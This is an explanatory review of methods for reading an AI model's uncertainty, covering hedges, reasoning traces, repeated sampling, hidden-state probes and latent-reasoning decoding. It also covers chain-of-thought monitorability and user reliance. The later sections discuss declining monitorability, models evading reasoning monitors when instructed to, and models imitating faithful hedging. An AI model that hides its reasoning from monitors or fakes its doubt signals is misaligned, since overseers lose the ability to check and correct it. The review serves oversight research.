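
| Access | Erasure | Exaggeration | Distortion | Cost |
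|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | No | No | Only hedges that fail to predict errors, given an answer key | One response |
| Summary of the trace | Doubt that is in the summary but not the answer | No | As above | One response |
| Full trace | Doubt that is in the trace but not the answer | Rarely | As above | Reading thousands of tokens, if the provider releases them |
| Repeated runs | Yes, compared with sampling agreement | Yes | Yes, over many questions | Ten or more responses |
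| Hidden states | Yes, compared with a probe or similar reading | Yes | Yes, over many questions | The model's weights, and often marked answers |

### The answer alone

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured how well the hedges in final answers indicate whether the answers are correct. They trained a small model on people's ratings to convert a hedged sentence into a confidence from 0 to 100. Its typical error on new sentences was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5. The test was easier than ordinary reading because the researchers removed much of the disagreement among readers about what a hedge means. They kept only about a quarter of their 50,000 ratings, those close to the average for each level of confidence.

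They then compared hedges with stated confidence and with repeated samples on three sets of factual questions. These are averages over the three sets:

| Signal | GPT-5 mini: ECE | AUROC | gpt-oss-120b: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges, ordinary prompt | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Hedges, prompt asks for them | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Stated confidence | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
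| Repeated samples | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Telling the model to hedge when uncertain made its hedges more informative, with almost no downside. Asking for a numerical confidence ranked answers better, and repeated sampling gave the best calibration. Refusals count as zero confidence in the AUROC figures, which may explain why GPT-5 mini's unprompted hedges scored 0.76 on SimpleQA, the hardest set, but only 0.54 and 0.57 on the other two.

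### Summaries and full traces

Users of commercial reasoning models often see a summary instead of the reasoning trace. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), these summaries are a small fraction of the hidden reasoning, and a cheaper, less capable model typically writes them.

No published study appears to have measured whether doubt expressed in a reasoning trace survives in its summary. If a trace contains three hedged sentences and the summary keeps one sentence in five, regardless of hedging, the chance that no hedge survives is about 0.8³, or 51%. An unhedged summary would therefore be weak evidence of an unhedged trace. A summariser that kept only the steps leading to the answer would also remove the rival answers. Summaries could also contain hedges that the trace lacked, if the summariser wrote cautiously. Pandey and colleagues found hedges in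 summaries from three commercial models but had no full traces to compare them with. Researchers could settle the question by summarising traces from an open model and rating how decisive both versions sound.

With the full trace, an overseer can notice doubt that the answer omits, as in the unanswerable video questions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* similarly argues that reading the trace can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than monitoring only actions and outputs. But the trace is a poor guide to whether the doubt it expresses is exaggerated, because Boppana and colleagues' probe of the model's internal states could often predict the answer well before a monitor that read the text.

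### Four kinds of doubt in hidden states

Agreement among repeated runs tends to stay better calibrated than answer-token confidence after written reasoning, but each extra run costs as much as the first. Hidden states offer a way to estimate uncertainty from one run. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, do this without training a probe on marked answers. They start from lists of words that express doubt or certainty, sorted into four categories: ambiguity, incomplete information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty. For each word, they calculate the direction in the hidden states, about two thirds of the way through the network, that makes the model more likely to produce it. Then, for each category,

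doubt direction = average direction of doubt words − average direction of certainty words

After making the four directions perpendicular to one another, they measure how far a hidden state points along each. This gives four numbers, α, for every token in a trace. The score for the whole trace is

uncertainty = A · H̄

where H̄ is the average entropy of the next-token distributions and A measures how far the hidden state points towards doubt at the marker that ends the thinking. To compute A, they divide α by its length, double it, apply log(1 + eˣ) to each of the four numbers and take the length of the result. A is about 2.6 if the state points equally towards all four kinds of doubt and 0.6 if it points equally away from them. Dividing by the length removes the strength of the signal, so a state with only a trace of doubt can get the same A as one with a great deal.

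Braun and colleagues tested the score on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, with 1,000 questions from each of four sets. Since wrong answers tend to follow longer traces, they also calculated AUROC among responses of similar length:

| Method | What it needs | AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Model judges its own answer | A second pass | 0.567 | 0.556 |
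| Ten samples compared by meaning | Repeated runs | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average entropy | Token probabilities | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Direction fitted to labelled data | Hidden states and labels | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| U-Space score | Hidden states and token probabilities | 0.711 | 0.692 |

The U-Space score was the best of these, but hidden states added only about 0.03 to what average entropy already provided. Trace length did about as well as ten samples until the researchers controlled for it. An overseer who only wants to predict errors has no reason to ignore length, but controlling for it shows whether a method measures anything else.

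There is less evidence for the readings of the four separate kinds of doubt than for the combined score. When Braun and colleagues added one of the directions to a model's hidden states, the model hesitated even on simple questions, so the directions do influence behaviour. But they may also respond when a model writes about uncertainty without being uncertain itself. In one example, Qwen3.5 writes that Shakespeare never specifies whether Hamlet was left-handed, and the tokens register as "incomplete information". The model could be entirely sure that the play doesn't specify this, in which case an overseer who took the reading as the model's own doubt would be wrong. Braun and colleagues warn that the method is not a calibrated safety detector and should not replace independent checks where mistakes would have serious consequences.

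### Continuous reasoning leaves no text to read

Even if continuous reasoning keeps more uncertainty inside a model, it leaves no written reasoning for an overseer to read or summarise. Unless the model also learns to report that uncertainty, only overseers who can access and decode its hidden states would benefit.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tried to do this for Coconut and CODI models built on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B. They used school arithmetic because the models barely needed their latent steps on logic puzzles. One problem was to find the total time for three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When they converted a Coconut model's latent steps into next-token distributions, "30", "40" and "70" were each the most probable token at one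 of the steps, in that order.

To repeat this for the whole dataset, they searched the ten most probable tokens at each latent step for the numbers in a known solution, in an order that made the calculation possible. They found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the questions the models answered correctly, and in 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. As a control, they looked for five solutions from other questions, and found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time. The higher rates count numbers in the question as available to the model. When those numbers didn't count as available, the rate for correct answers fell to between 8% and 17% in three of the four models, which mostly encoded the results of calculations and not the numbers that went into them.

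An overseer normally has no known solution to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method, which lists the calculations that could have produced the top number at each latent step and tests them by editing the question. If a step contains 40 because the model multiplied 5 by 8, changing the 8 in the question to 9 should change the 40 to 45. For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, this method found a full solution behind 93% of correct answers when each calculation had to pass one of three such tests, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rates for wrong answers were up to 62 percentage points lower.

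Decoding a model's latent steps therefore gives evidence about whether its answer is right. Suppose that a third of a model's answers are right, and that the method finds a solution for 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. An answer with a decoded solution then has a 60% chance of being right, compared with 7% for an answer without one. This helps predict correctness but doesn't measure how unsure the model was. For some wrong answers, the internal states encoded a correct solution as well as an incorrect one, with the incorrect one encoded more strongly. This comes closer to giving an overseer an alternative answer to read.

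These results come from small models that learned their latent steps from written solutions, which may be why the steps resemble written ones. With Coconut, the share of verified solutions was up to 49 percentage points lower for the larger Llama model than for GPT-2, though with CODI it changed little. The second method worked only on questions whose numbers were all different and took one token each. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that standard decoding tools may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, with less influence from written language.

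In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of analysis to models of up to eight billion parameters. They trained a linear map from latent vectors to the hidden states at the ends of the corresponding written steps. Mapping raised the vectors' cosine similarity to those states by 0.61, and they conclude that latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of the reasoning. But the unmapped vectors are a weak baseline, since a map that always produced the average written state might also beat them. Removing every latent vector changed the answer in only 10.7% of cases, so much of what the map recovers may have little influence on the answer.

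### Do leading models still reason in text?

As of September 2026, leading models still wrote their reasoning in English, according to Chivers (2026) in *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*. A year earlier, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had called this readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for safety. That fragility became a pressing concern when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, because part of the model reportedly uses recurrent depth, which passes hidden states through the same layers several times. Such a model still picks tokens, unlike Coconut in its latent mode, but it can do more computation before picking each one. Fortune (2026) reported that part of Astra's reasoning therefore never appears in text.

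OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, and notes that Pachocki did not deny that the model uses recurrence.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can identify things such as harmful intent from what a model does or writes. In its safety overview, OpenAI calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research but acknowledges that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that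 comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. According to Gizmodo, the card also says that OpenAI will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit it does not define.

Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decrease to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture. Both can matter, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Korbak co-wrote. Better base models and some architectural changes allow more reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what they write in their reasoning traces. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

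This work is about detecting misbehaviour and doesn't measure how well a reasoning trace conveys doubt. But if a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, it may also resolve doubts along the way without writing them down. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues for protecting exact reasoning traces, so outsiders may see little of what the model does write.

### What readers do with visible doubt

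An accurate signal of doubt helps only if it changes what people do. The review in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) finds that how a language model words its uncertainty can change how much people rely on it, and that explanations can increase reliance without improving the decisions people make with AI advice.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants saw an AI's advice with no reasoning, brief reasoning or extensive reasoning. When they had no information beyond the AI's, 88.7% of final decisions agreed with it without reasoning and 90.7% with extensive reasoning. In a second phase, participants also had a crucial fact that they knew the AI lacked, which gave them grounds to defer to it less. Agreement was lower, at 77.3% without reasoning, but brief reasoning raised it to 81.3% and extensive reasoning to 81.7%.

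Readers also struggle to judge the reasoning itself. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested readers on chains of reasoning with deliberate errors. Their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who missed an error often kept relying on the model.

Hesitation in a reasoning trace doesn't reliably make readers more cautious. In a small test of a visualisation tool, *ReTrace* (2025), some participants had more doubts after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations. Most of the others reported having fewer, because following the reasoning made them feel that they understood it. The questions were easy, and participants judged about nine in ten answers correctly in every condition, so the test had little chance of detecting an effect on accuracy.

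Marking the uncertain parts of an answer more precisely can backfire too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, compared marking uncertainty in single tokens, in relations between claims, and in the whole output. Marking tokens increased people's agreement with the AI but didn't make them better at finding its errors. Marking relations or the whole output lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. People who saw marked relations also clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches, apparently because they relied on the markings instead of checking. An overseer might therefore do better using a confidence signal to decide which answers someone must check than showing it to readers and hoping they check the right ones.

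### Does an overseer need sincerity or correctness?

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that developers should pursue faithful uncertainty as a goal in its own right, alongside accuracy. The paper defines metacognition as a model's ability to be aware of its own uncertainty and act on it. It argues that models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising what they don't know.

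Their main evidence is that confidence signals separate right from wrong answers only moderately well, with AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. They simulate a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by declining to answer when in doubt, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. The simulated error rate and AUROC are close to those Braun and colleagues measured. Their three models were wrong about 25% of the time on average, and the U-Space score had an AUROC of 0.711.

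Yona, Geva and Matias propose that the model give its doubtful answers with a hedge. Suppose the simulated model answers 100 questions, 75 of them correctly, and the 5% target is a share of all questions. It would state 41 answers plainly, 36 of them right, and hedge the other 59, 39 of them right. A model that declined to answer when in doubt would have withheld those 39 correct answers. The three researchers also consider faithful hedging more achievable than eliminating errors, because hedging only requires the model to report its own state, while avoiding every error would require it to identify which of its beliefs are false. Errors made with real confidence, which they call "honest mistakes", would remain.

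One objection is that an overseer needs to know whether an answer is right, and a sincere report can be wrong, as with the imagined model that had absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy forums. Hedging also leaves the trade-off between errors and lost answers to the reader, rather than removing it as Yona, Geva and Matias suggest. A reader who can't tolerate mistakes would have to check or discard all 59 hedged answers to avoid the 20 wrong ones among them, and would still accept 5 wrong answers that the model stated plainly. Readers with less at stake could use the hedged answers as they are, which is an advantage over a model that applies one threshold for everyone.

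They answer the complaint that hedges annoy users by saying that a model can flag just one date or one line of code. The experiment with marked tokens casts some doubt on whether such precise flags would help.

An overseer can test whether a model's hedges are faithful by comparing them with how much its answers agree over repeated runs. This works even for questions nobody has solved, because the overseer doesn't need to know the right answers. Faithful hedging also helps the overseer locate the problem. If a model hedges and turns out to be wrong, it needed more information, which it could have searched for if it acted on its own doubt. If it sounds sure while its answers disagree across runs, the fault is in how it reports its confidence. However, a model could learn to imitate faithful hedging, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, so Yona, Geva and Matias want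 evaluations to test whether the hedges depend on the model's internal state.

An overseer can use answers already marked right or wrong to convert a model's sincere confidence into an estimate of correctness. If the answers a model gave with 90% confidence were right 70% of the time, the overseer can read its next 90% as 70%. This works only while the relation between confidence and correctness holds, and Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a given hedge shifts from one task to another. A hedge that perfectly reflected how often a model's repeated answers agree would give the overseer no more information than the repeated runs, although it would require only one response. For familiar tasks with known answers, confidence trained or adjusted towards correctness is therefore the better guide. On unfamiliar questions, an overseer can't check that adjustment, but can still check whether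 the model's words match its repeated answers.
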